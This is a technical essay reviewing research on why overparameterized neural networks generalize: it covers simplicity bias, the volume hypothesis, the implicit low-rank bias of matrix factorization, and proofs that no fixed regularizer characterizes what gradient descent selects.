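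Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, weakened the simplicity bias of 10-layer tanh networks by giving them larger random weights. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1 (before the usual scaling for layer width), the bias toward simple functions nearly canceled the greater number of complex ones. At 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that they dominated. The researchers then trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs with the same variant of stochastic gradient descent. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the remaining inputs. On very complex targets, both did poorly. Larger initial weights also increased test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

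This is good evidence that the bias matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training method. The random weights were also the initialization, and in diagonal networks the scale of the initialization alone can change which solution gradient flow selects. A further calculation, which doesn't involve an optimizer, helps separate the two effects. For each level of complexity, the researchers multiplied its probability under random weights by an estimate of how likely the best functions at that level were to fit the training data. The results predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks.

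The bias also depends on the network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave various networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the outputs by compression, by average frequency in a Fourier decomposition, and by average order in a polynomial decomposition. The three measures agreed closely. Almost all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised it. Width had no effect.

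Teney and colleagues also built a network without a preference for low frequencies. With random parameters, it produces functions that look like white noise. They could train it with gradient descent but found it practically useless. So at least in this case, gradient descent did not make up for the architecture's lack of a simplicity bias. But when the target function is complex, as in modular arithmetic, an architecture that favors more complex functions can generalize better.

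### Does gradient descent follow the same odds?

Results about random networks apply to trained ones only if training finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as randomly sampling parameters that fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a network to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times from random starts on the same 10,000 images, stopping each run once it classified them all correctly, and recorded its labels for 100 test images. They then estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would give each set of labels. Drawing such parameters directly would take far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes an infinitely wide random network.

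There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label the test images, but a few tens of them made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For these labelings, the two methods' probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for stochastic gradient descent and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The researchers found similar agreement for other datasets, architectures and optimizers, along with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size.

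The concentration on a few labelings is less surprising than it sounds, because only 5,051 of the 10^30 labelings have two or fewer errors, and any method with an error near 2% must put much of its probability on them. The agreement between the two methods' probabilities is better evidence. But the researchers also found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so much of this agreement may simply mean that both methods tend to misclassify the same images.

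### The volume hypothesis

If the architecture does the selecting, we should still get networks that generalize well when we replace gradient descent with *Guess and Check*, which draws random parameter settings until one fits the training data. According to the *volume hypothesis*, this works because, among the parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

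The set of minima often extends to infinity, so "volume" needs a definition. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a *prior*, the distribution from which Guess and Check draws its guesses. The volume of a group of settings is then the probability that a setting drawn from the prior belongs to the group, given that it fits the data. In the example x1 + 2·x2 = 5, suppose each parameter has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The settings that fit are then centered on the minimum-norm solution (1, 2) and spread along the line with standard deviation σ. A single draw that fits typically misses (1, 2) by about σ, whereas gradient descent from the origin converges to it exactly.

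### Why guessing can generalize

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved that Guess and Check generalizes if the target function is not too improbable. Berchenko (2024) made a similar argument for random trees that compute Boolean functions.

Let p be the probability that a random parameter setting computes the target function. The target fits every training set, so Guess and Check stops no later than its first draw of the target, which takes 1/p guesses on average. The guesses don't depend on the data, so we could write them down in advance. Guess and Check therefore chooses from a fixed list of about 1/p functions, however many functions the network can represent.

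For a fixed list, the standard bound for a finite class applies. A function with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). With 1/p functions on the list, the probability that any such function fits is at most (1/p)·e^(−εN). To keep this below δ, we need

N ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose p = 2^(−20), so the list has about a million functions. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the bound is (13.9 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 340 examples. Halving p adds only about 14. The number of guesses is random and depends on the data, so the exact theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues requires about 500 examples. They also show that the fraction of bad solutions shrinks exponentially with more data. With 2,000 examples, solutions with an error of 5% or more would almost always make up about a millionth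 of the volume.

The bound is useful only if p is not extremely small, and redundancy in the network makes p larger. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, with 1,100 weights that can each take four values, including zero, and that a network with only 2 hidden units can compute the target. The large network computes the same function if two of its units copy the small network, which fixes 22 weights, and the other 98 units have outgoing weights of zero. The remaining 980 weights can take any values. So p is at least 4^(−120), and the exact theorem requires at most about 3,500 examples, compared with about 31,000 if we count all 1,100 weights. Running Guess and Check could take 4^120 guesses, but the number of examples depends only on the logarithm of that number.

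For real tasks, p is unknown. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backward from the test error of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Their bound would explain an error of 30% if a network with an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters could label every image correctly, but nobody has found such a network.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, proved a stronger conclusion under stronger assumptions. If the parameters have D dimensions and the settings that compute the target exactly form a set of dimension D*, then with

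N ≥ D − D* + 1

examples, a random interpolating solution has a test error of exactly zero, with probability 1. The reason is that each new example lowers the dimension of the set of wrong solutions by at least one. After D − D* + 1 examples, this set has a lower dimension than the set of correct solutions, so its volume is zero by comparison. For a version of the 100-unit network with continuous weights and tanh units, D is 1,100 and D* is at least 980, so 121 examples are enough. The theorem requires real-valued outputs without any noise, a network that can represent the target exactly, and smooth units, which excludes ReLU. Even slightly noisy data would break the argument, because fitting the noise exactly would rule out the target itself.

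### Soft preferences instead of a special optimizer

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that large models can generalize without a special contribution from the optimizer. A model needs enough flexibility to fit the data and a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. Wilson's main example is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each coefficient, so it uses high-order terms only when the data require them. On three test problems of differing complexity, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one at every sample size.

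To make this precise, Wilson uses a bound that gives each function h its own prior probability P(h), chosen before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2N).

The size of the model doesn't appear in the bound, and the training method doesn't have to use the prior. A common prior gives higher probability to functions that compress into smaller files. Wilson cites a 2022 result that used this approach to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The bound is looser than the one for Guess and Check because it also allows training errors. With P(h) = 2^(−20), 340 examples and no training errors, it guarantees only that the test error is at most about 16%.

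This bound explains why a compressible solution generalizes, but not why training finds one. In the polynomial example, an explicit penalty favors compressible solutions. For neural networks, Wilson suggests that extra parameters have this effect by increasing the relative volume of flat solutions, which tend to be more compressible. As evidence that the optimizer's bias is unnecessary, Wilson cites experiments in which full-batch gradient descent did nearly as well as stochastic gradient descent, and others in which Guess and Check was competitive. Both descent methods follow gradients, so the full-batch results show only that mini-batch noise is unnecessary. The Guess and Check results address the question more directly, but later experiments dispute them. Mingard and colleagues (2025) also allow that stochastic gradient descent may add useful biases, for example by helping networks learn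 features.

### Is volume an explanation?

Even if good solutions have most of the volume, that may explain little about why random solutions usually generalize. Volume here means the probability of a random draw, so the explanation only restates what it is meant to explain. Valle Pérez and colleagues made a similar point about accounts based on how easily training finds flat minima, which don't explain why some solutions occupy so much more volume than others.

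Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) add in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the hypothesis is ill-defined if we state it in terms of the training data alone, because which solutions generalize depends on the target. In the example x1 + 2·x2 = 5 with σ = 0.5, most draws predict well on new inputs if the true parameters are (1, 2), and almost none do if they are (5, 0), even though the training example, the prior and the volumes are the same in both cases.

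Pakman and colleagues therefore treat simplicity bias as the more basic claim and large volume as its consequence. We can measure simplicity bias before choosing a target or collecting training data, because it depends only on the architecture and the prior. It also leads to a testable prediction, that networks generalize well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. The experiments on Boolean functions support this prediction.

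I think this reply succeeds, but simplicity bias leads to good generalization only if real targets are simple in the same sense as the functions the network favors, so that match now needs explaining. Success on image data suggests that the two often match, but Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows which measure of complexity best captures real-world regularities.

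## Does gradient descent minimize a norm? The test of matrix factorization

For image classifiers, it's unclear which measure of simplicity matters. Matrices have two standard measures, the rank and the nuclear norm, so they are better for testing whether training minimizes one. The usual test is *matrix completion*, which is filling in a matrix from some of its entries, for example predicting how users would rate films they haven't seen. The known entries are the training data and the missing ones are the test data.

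The missing entries can't be recovered unless the true matrix has some structure. The usual assumption is that it has low *rank*, meaning that it is a sum of a few terms, each a column times a row. Minimizing rank is computationally hard in the worst case, but minimizing the nuclear norm is a convex problem. If the rank is low and enough entries are known, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm is typically the true matrix.

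### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, took 300 random linear measurements of a 50×50 positive semidefinite matrix of rank 2. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries, so many matrices fit the measurements. They wrote the unknown matrix as X = UUᵀ, with U also 50×50 so that the factorization didn't limit the rank. Gradient descent on U recovered the true matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps. Gradient descent on X itself also fit the measurements, but its reconstruction was poor. Even with 25 measurements, too few to recover the true matrix, gradient descent on U still ended at a matrix with a low nuclear norm.

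These results led to the conjecture that Belabbas later studied. It concerns gradient flow that starts from α times a fixed full-rank matrix. If the endpoints approach a fit as α shrinks to zero, that fit is conjectured to have the smallest nuclear norm of all fits.

They proved it for measurements tr(AiX) = yi whose matrices Ai commute, with a start at αI, where I is the identity matrix. In that case gradient flow has the solution

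X = e^S·X(0)·e^S, with S = s1·A1 + … + sq·Aq,

where each si accumulates the error on one measurement over time. An eigenvalue λ of S becomes an eigenvalue α·e^(2λ) of X. For this to stay finite and nonzero as α shrinks, λ must be close to ½·log(1/α), and no λ can be much larger. Now divide S by ½·log(1/α) and call the result N = ν1·A1 + … + νq·Aq. Its eigenvalues are at most about 1, and they are close to 1 in every direction where X is nonzero. For any other positive semidefinite fit Y, up to an error that vanishes with α,

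tr(Y) ≥ tr(NY) = ν1·y1 + … + νq·yq = tr(NX) = tr(X).

Since the trace here equals the nuclear norm, no other fit has a smaller nuclear norm. If the Ai don't commute, the order in which the errors occur affects X, and the formula for X no longer holds.

For the general case, Gunasekar and colleagues relied on experiments. One used MovieLens, a collection of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users:

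| Method | Nuclear norm | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimization of the nuclear norm | 8,391 | 0.288 |
| Gradient descent on the factors | 8,876 | 0.263 |
| Gradient descent on the matrix itself | 20,912 | 1.000 |

Factorized gradient descent came within 6% of the smallest norm, which seems to support the conjecture. But it also predicted better than the true minimizer, which we would not expect from the norm alone. Gunasekar and colleagues saw similar gaps in some simulations. They suggested that the initialization might not have been small enough, that numerical approximation might have caused the gaps, or that the conjecture might need weakening. They also searched a grid of up to 150,000 completion problems on 3×3 matrices, and for small initializations nearly all the solutions were close to the minimum norm.

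### Deeper factorizations

A *deep matrix factorization* represents the matrix as a product of N factors, W = WN···W1. This is a neural network with N layers and no nonlinear units. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, used it to complete random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. When few entries were known, depths 3 and 4 gave much smaller errors than depth 2.

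The existing theory could not explain this. Arora and colleagues extended the commuting theorem, showing that the selected solution has the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. They also ruled out the natural guess that deeper factorizations minimize a quasi-norm closer to rank, by constructing commuting problems where the selected solution is not even a local minimum of that quasi-norm.

They therefore compared the factorizations with the minimum-norm solution directly. When many entries were known, all the methods gave the same solution. When few were known, the factorizations ended at a higher nuclear norm and a lower *effective rank* than the minimum-norm solution. Effective rank is a continuous version of rank that is near 1 when one singular value dominates and equals the full dimension when all are equal. The difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and at depth 2 it grew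 when training started closer to zero. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments, because on these problems the solution with the smallest norm does not have the lowest effective rank. Arora and colleagues proposed the opposite conjecture, that for any norm there are sets of known entries for which gradient descent with small steps and a start near zero is not guaranteed to find the solution with the smallest norm.

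Their explanation concerns how fast singular values grow. It assumes *balanced initialization*, which requires

W(j+1)ᵀ·W(j+1) = Wj·Wjᵀ

for every pair of neighboring factors. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the two sides constant, just as it keeps w1² − w2² constant in the model w1·w2, so factors that start balanced stay balanced. The simplest case has N equal numbers w with product σ = w^N. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to σ, each factor changes at the rate −g·w^(N−1), and therefore

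dσ/dt = −N·g·σ^(2 − 2/N).

The singular values of a balanced product obey the same equation, with g measured along the corresponding singular vectors. At equal g, a singular value of 0.01 grows 100 times slower than one of 1 at depth 2, about 460 times slower at depth 3, and 1,000 times slower at depth 4. Large singular values therefore outgrow small ones, and a few of them account for most of the solution's size.

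Initializations near zero are approximately balanced because both sides of the balance condition are tiny. Balance is harder to assume for ordinary networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) states that there is no reason to expect it under practical initialization.

### A problem on which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen proved the opposite conjecture with a 2×2 matrix in which only the top-left entry is missing. Every solution has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is the missing entry.

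The nuclear norm of a solution is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0. Both singular values are then 1, so the matrix is as far from rank one as any solution can be. No solution has rank exactly one, because the determinant is −1 for every x, but solutions get closer to rank one as x grows. At x = 100, for example, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01. A preference for a small norm should keep x near zero, while a preference for low rank should push it toward infinity.

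When a balanced factorization of any depth N ≥ 2 is trained by gradient flow, the exponent 2 − 2/N is at least 1, so the relative rate at which a singular value shrinks stays bounded over any finite time. A nonzero singular value can therefore approach zero but never reach it. The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the two singular values, so the determinant also stays nonzero. Because it changes continuously, it keeps its sign.

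Suppose it starts positive. Writing wij for the current entries, we have at every moment

x·w22 > w12·w21.

As training fits the data, w12 and w21 approach 1, so the right-hand side does too. When w22 reaches 0.01, x must exceed about 100, and when w22 reaches 0.001, x must exceed about 1,000. The loss can go to zero only if x goes to infinity. Any norm of the matrix is at least a constant times |x|, minus another constant, so every norm grows without limit while the matrix approaches rank one.

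The starting determinant is positive with probability one half if the entries of one factor are independent and symmetric around zero, because flipping the sign of a row in that factor gives an equally likely start with the opposite determinant. Scaling the start down doesn't change the sign. The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, which Razin and Cohen proved for depth 2 when the product starts at a small positive multiple of the identity.

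The result also holds when the data change. If the two off-diagonal entries are z and z′ and the remaining known entry is ε, then starting from a matrix whose determinant has the same sign as z·z′ leads to norms of order |z·z′|/|ε| or more. With z = z′ = 1 and ε = 0.01, training must end at x ≥ 100, with a nuclear norm of at least 100.01, whereas the smallest possible nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0.01. Training can therefore end far from the minimum norm even when the solution stays finite.

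In experiments at several depths, |x| grew as the loss fell, with or without exact balance. The runs first followed a common curve, then left it, and |x| grew less after that. Smaller step sizes, smaller initializations and greater depth all strengthened the effect, and going from depth 2 to depth 3 mattered most.

Razin and Cohen acknowledge that they did not formally refute the 2017 conjecture, which assumes that the endpoints converge to a solution that fits the data. From the finite version of the example alone, one could also still argue for a weaker claim, that training minimizes the norm among the solutions it can reach. Training from a positive determinant can end only at solutions with x ≥ 100, and among those x = 100 has the smallest nuclear norm.

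Razin and Cohen also tested whether the preference for low rank extends beyond matrices. A *tensor* is an array with any number of indices, and its rank is the smallest number of terms that sum to it, where each term is a product of one vector per index. *Tensor factorization* trains those vectors. They used it to fill in missing entries of rank-one tensors of size 8×8×8 and 8×8×8×8, allowing enough terms to represent any tensor of those sizes. When the initial values were small, gradient descent found low-rank solutions close to the true tensor, whereas training the entries directly left every missing entry at zero. The evidence was experimental, but it covered a nonlinear model, since tensor factorization corresponds to a neural network that multiplies signals together. *Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025) describes later theory for deeper, hierarchical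 tensor factorizations, which also favor low rank under a suitable definition of rank. For the corresponding convolutional networks, this means favoring local patterns.

### Raising the rank one step at a time

A preference for low rank does not yet say how training finds a low-rank matrix. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, answer with an algorithm that they call *Greedy Low-Rank Learning*. For the model X = UUᵀ it works as follows:

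1. Start with X = 0 and no columns in U.
2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-one term to X lowers the loss fastest. This is the top eigenvector of minus the gradient with respect to X.
3. Add a tiny column to U in that direction and run gradient descent on all the columns until it stops.
4. If the loss has reached its minimum, return X. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Gradient flow from a tiny full-rank initialization follows almost the same path. After the nearly rank-one phase that Belabbas described, the flow approaches the point where the algorithm's first round stops. If that point doesn't fit the data, it is a saddle point, and the flow eventually leaves along the direction that grows fastest there, which raises the rank by one.

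When every entry is known and training starts from αI, an eigenvalue μ of the target appears after a time proportional to log(1/α)/μ. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, the second takes twice as long to appear as the first, and a smaller α lengthens the stage when only the first has appeared.

Li and colleagues proved that the two paths agree in the first round if the top eigenvalue is unique. For later rounds, their proof requires further conditions, including that each round ends at a local minimum among matrices of its rank, which they expect to hold in general. In experiments on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, the two paths got closer as the initialization got smaller.

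They used this analysis to construct a formal counterexample to the 2017 conjecture. In it, a symmetric 4×4 matrix has known entries 1 at (1,3), 100 at (1,4) and 100 at (2,3), and their mirror images. The positive semidefinite fit with the smallest nuclear norm, 400, has 100 in every diagonal entry and 1 in the other missing entries. The fit uuᵀ, with u = (1, 100, 1, 100), has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient flow converges to uuᵀ as the start shrinks toward zero, provided the start is positive semidefinite and has a nonzero component along the first growth direction. Both fits are positive semidefinite, so the weaker account based on reachable solutions also fails.

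The greedy account also explains why depth helps. Suppose the first round already fits the data, and let μ1 and μ2 be the two largest growth rates at zero. At depth 2, the solution's distance from rank one is at least of order α^(1 − μ2/μ1). At depth 3 or more, it is of order α, under some extra conditions. If μ2/μ1 = 0.9 and α = 10⁻⁶, these distances are about 0.25 and 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. A deeper factorization can therefore find a low-rank solution from an initialization that is far too large for depth 2. Going beyond depth 3 brings little further improvement.

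As a replacement for the nuclear norm, however, Greedy Low-Rank Learning lacks much of what made an auxiliary problem attractive. It has no regularizer that we could evaluate on two solutions to see which one training would select. To find the selected solution, we have to run the algorithm on the data, and each round is itself a run of gradient descent. Because the algorithm is greedy, it also may not find the lowest-rank solution.

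Using rank itself as the regularizer would restore the simple form, but rank is often the same for different solutions. All the solutions of the 2×2 problem have rank two, yet training moves steadily in one direction among them. Rank also jumps between whole numbers, so it has no useful gradient, which the stationarity condition in Belabbas's compatibility test requires.

### When the norm is still right

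Defenders of the norm account can reply that these counterexamples are special. Gunasekar and colleagues had already said that their experiments strongly supported at least an approximate version of the conjecture on a wide range of problems. A theorem also covers typical random measurements, which satisfy the *restricted isometry property*, meaning that they approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. With enough such measurements, factorized gradient descent from a small start recovers the true low-rank matrix, which is also the minimum-norm solution. Belabbas's tame spectrum condition covers some further cases.

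The reply is correct about those measurements, but Arora and colleagues point out that the solution with the smallest norm there is also the one with the lowest rank, so success supports both accounts equally. The two accounts differ mainly when data are scarce, and there the experiments support rank. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, used factorizations to recover a 20×20 matrix of rank 2, which has 76 degrees of freedom, from random measurements. Depths 3 and 4 succeeded with close to 76 measurements, while depth 2 needed considerably more.

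For matrix completion, the pattern of known entries gives a more precise answer. Bai and colleagues call the entries *connected* if we can get from any known entry to any other by moving between known entries in the same row or column. They trained depth-2 factorizations from small random starts on three 3×3 problems, each adding one entry to the last:

| Known entries | Connected | Solution found |
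|---|---|---|
| (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (3,3) | No | Neither lowest rank nor smallest nuclear norm |
| The same and (2,2) | No | Smallest nuclear norm, but not lowest rank |
| The same, (2,2) and (3,1) | Yes | Lowest rank, but not smallest nuclear norm |

In the middle problem, the known entries form two separate blocks, each with no entries missing. Bai and colleagues proved that for such patterns training finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, provided the runs converge to a fit as the starting values shrink. For connected patterns, their evidence that training finds the lowest-rank fit comes from experiments. Their theorem for this case assumes that training reaches the best fit at each rank along the way, and they don't explain why connected data would lead it to do so.

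The greedy account can also fail when the observed entries are disconnected. Suppose the four corners of a 3×3 matrix are 1, 3, 3 and 9 and the center is 5. The vector (1, √5, 3) times its own transpose fits these entries with rank one. But the corners and the center share no row or column, so their parameters evolve independently. Training fits the corners first and the center later, and ends at rank two, with missing entries that depend on the random start. Greedy Low-Rank Learning sets those entries to zero instead. The two differ because the rank-one stage ends at a saddle point among rank-one matrices, but the algorithm assumes a local minimum. Every positive semidefinite completion, including the rank-one completion and the one with zeros, has trace 15, the smallest possible nuclear norm, so the nuclear norm doesn't identify the solution either.

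Recent work mostly treats low rank as a tendency of the training dynamics. Zhao notes that the universal nuclear-norm conjecture is false, though related recovery results hold under restricted isometry. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) attributes the tendency to growth that amplifies some directions and suppresses others. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model of 16-class classification, where effective rank fell with depth and rose with the size of the initialization.

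Low rank can even be temporary. If every entry of a noisy matrix is known, only one matrix fits, and it generally has full rank. Yet Chou and colleagues describe theorems showing that gradient descent learns the larger eigenvalues first, so stopping early can give a good low-rank approximation. If the eigenvalues are too close together, there may be no interval during training when stopping gives such an approximation. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies how noise in the target affects when this interval occurs and whether it exists. A regularizer that only selects among minima can't explain the low rank here, because there is only one minimum and training passes through the low-rank matrices before reaching it.

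## Can any fixed function describe the selection in nonlinear networks?

For nonlinear networks, no data-independent regularizer describes the selected solution in general, and a network with a single unit is enough to prove this. Matrix factorization shows only that norms do not explain the selection in general, which leaves open whether some other fixed function could.

### A single ReLU neuron

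In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir study the model σ(w·x), where σ(z) = max(z, 0), trained on squared loss by gradient flow from w = 0. They look for a function R(w) such that whenever training reaches zero loss, the endpoint minimizes R among all zero-loss solutions. At w = 0, the input to the ReLU is 0 for every example, and the slope there is undefined. If the slope were set to 0, as in PyTorch, w would never change, so Vardi and Shamir give it a positive value.

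Their counterexample has the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) with outputs 16, 18 and 0, where γ ≥ 0 is ours to choose. The first two examples force w1 = 5 and w2 = −1. The third only requires that γ(w2 + w3) not be positive. So (5, −1, s) is a solution for every s ≤ 0, whatever γ is, and the shortest solution is (5, −1, 0). Training ends at these values of s:

| γ | s at the end of training |
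|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

At the start, the first two examples pull w along 16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0), so w2 rises. That makes the third output positive when it should be 0, and the error pushes w3 down. Later w2 falls and w2 + w3 drops below zero. The third example then stops contributing to the gradient, so w3 no longer changes.

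The endpoints for γ = 0 and γ = 1 each fit both datasets, but training reaches one on the first dataset and the other on the second, so R must have the same value at both endpoints. Rotating all the inputs rotates the endpoint, and multiplying the outputs by a positive number multiplies the endpoint by the same number. We can therefore move from any nonzero w by a fixed small fraction of its length in any perpendicular direction without changing R. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point this way, so R depends only on length. Each move also lengthens the vector slightly, so R takes the same value at a sequence of lengths that grows without bound. Since R never decreases with length, it must also have that value at the lengths in between. R is therefore constant except possibly at w = 0, so it can't favor one nonzero solution over another. The proof works for three or more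 inputs.

Distance from the start still describes the selection approximately. Let w* be any zero-loss solution. Because σ never decreases, σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x) never has the opposite sign to w·x − w*·x, so gradient flow never increases the distance to w*. The endpoint is therefore at most as far from w* as the start was. If w* is the solution nearest the start, the triangle inequality implies that the endpoint is at most twice as far from the start as w* is. When training starts at w = 0, the endpoint's norm is at most twice the smallest norm of any solution.

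In the counterexample, the endpoint's norm is much closer to the minimum than the factor of 2 requires. With γ = 5, the endpoint is less than 0.1% longer than the shortest solution. But the factor of 2 alone would allow very different solutions. With the single example x1 + 2·x2 = 5, it would allow any solution up to length 4.47, so the neuron's output on the new input (1, 0) could be anything from 0 to 4.46.

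### Balancedness

The next simplest network multiplies the neuron's output by a second trainable weight, giving v·σ(w·x). Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by it doesn't change the output, so the loss is flat in that direction. Gradient flow moves at right angles to flat directions, which here means that

‖w‖² − v²

stays constant during training. This is *balancedness*, the one-neuron version of the condition on neighboring factors in matrix factorization. If training starts at w = 0 and v = ε, then v² = ‖w‖² + ε² at every moment, and as ε shrinks to zero the endpoints approach v = ‖w‖.

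A fixed regularizer can capture this property, for example by penalizing the difference between v and ‖w‖. Vardi and Shamir argue that it can capture nothing else, because R must be constant over all balanced parameters except zero. This result is less firm than the one for a single neuron because it assumes that on the data above, with γ = 5, the third entry of v·w stays negative in the limit of small ε. They support this assumption with simulations for ε from 1 down to 10⁻⁵, each run until the loss was below 10⁻¹⁵.

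Balancedness also doesn't determine which function the network computes. Among all pairs (w, v) with the same product v·w, the balanced one has the smallest ‖w‖² + v², so training picks the smallest weights that compute a given function.

*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) defines a *conservation law* as a function of the parameters that gradient flow keeps constant on every dataset. The gradient of such a function must be perpendicular to every direction in which some dataset could push the parameters, and the paper turns this condition into an algebraic test that counts the independent laws. For matrix factorization and the ReLU networks tested, the known balancedness laws were the only ones. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden ReLU units and one output has 1,100 weights and 100 such laws, one per unit, which leaves 1,000 dimensions undetermined.

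Even these conservation laws hold exactly only under plain gradient flow. Finite steps break them slightly, and *Keep the Momentum* (2024) reports that two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms have no conservation laws when trained with momentum.

### Two datasets that share two solutions

In *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues show that smooth units have the same problem, so it doesn't require the ReLU's kink or the convention at zero. They define a *method* as something that takes a dataset and returns a set of parameter settings, and a *regularization* as any map from one collection of methods to another. Implicit regularization maps methods that find minima to gradient flows from particular starts. In least squares, for example, it can map "return the minimum nearest to θ0" to gradient flow from θ0.

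Any pairing satisfies this definition, so it is not very informative until we ask whether a function describes the pairing. Let G(θ, θ0) be a function of the parameters θ and their starting values θ0, but not of the data. G characterizes the implicit regularization in the strong sense if, for every dataset and starting point, the endpoint is the only minimizer of G over the set of minima. In the weak sense, the endpoint only has to be one of the minimizers. A constant G always satisfies the weak condition, as it did with Belabbas's definitions.

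Suppose two datasets share the minima a and b, and training from the same starting point ends at a on the first dataset and at b on the second. Strong characterization would require G(a) < G(b) for the first dataset and G(b) < G(a) for the second, which is impossible for a fixed function G. Weak characterization would require G(a) = G(b). Zhang, Xu and colleagues call this the *two-point overlapping mechanism*, and Vardi and Shamir's pair of datasets is an instance of it.

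In least squares, training on two datasets from the same start cannot produce different solutions a and b that each fit both datasets. If both solutions fit, a − b is perpendicular to every input in either dataset. The displacements from the start to a and b are weighted sums of these inputs, so a − b is perpendicular to both displacements and therefore to their difference. That difference is a − b itself, so a = b. This argument fails for a nonlinear unit because the directions in which an example can push the parameters change during training.

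One example is a sigmoid neuron with output a/(1 + e^(−wx)), trained on a single example (x, y). The solutions form the curve a = y·(1 + e^(−wx)). The curves for the examples (1, 1) and (12.307, 1.4) cross twice, near (w, a) = (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). Starting from (0.922, 2.868), training on the first example ends near the first crossing, and training on the second ends near the other. The sigmoid is almost flat at the larger input, so training on the second example changes a but barely changes w. The choice of solution affects predictions on new data, since the two solutions output 0.96 and 0.70 for the input 0.

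Their *one-point overlapping mechanism* uses several paths that reach the same endpoint from different directions. If G is smooth and characterizes the selection at least weakly, it takes its lowest value on each dataset's set of minima at that endpoint, so its gradient there must be perpendicular to all of these sets. If the sets cross at enough different angles, the gradient must be zero.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained the softplus neuron a·log(1 + e^(wx)) from w = 0.3 and a = 1 on a single example whose correct output is minus the neuron's initial output. During training, w depends on a only through a², so when a reaches −1, w is back at 0.3. They ran this with the inputs 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, and all four paths ended at w = 0.3 and a = −1 from different directions. This rules out distance from the start as the regularizer, because the gradient of squared distance is zero only at the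 start.

Both mechanisms have limits. Zhang, Xu and colleagues apply the two-point mechanism widely by designing the activation function to fit the counterexample. The one-point mechanism works for any positive, increasing, differentiable activation, but it rules out less, mainly strongly convex functions G. It extends to networks with many hidden neurons, though only for a single training example. The researchers also prove that for common activations, with some exceptions, a small change to the data can't create a second shared solution close to the first. So a fixed function might still work for a narrow family of datasets. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every dataset, but these papers don't measure how often counterexamples arise in typical data.

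### Letting the regularizer depend on the data

Both papers suggest letting the regularizer depend on the data. Some informative regularizers already do, such as the penalty equivalent to early stopping and the weighted ℓ1 norm that label noise favors, and these two use only the inputs.

With unlimited access to the data, the reply always succeeds and explains nothing, since Belabbas's trivial problem then counts as an answer.

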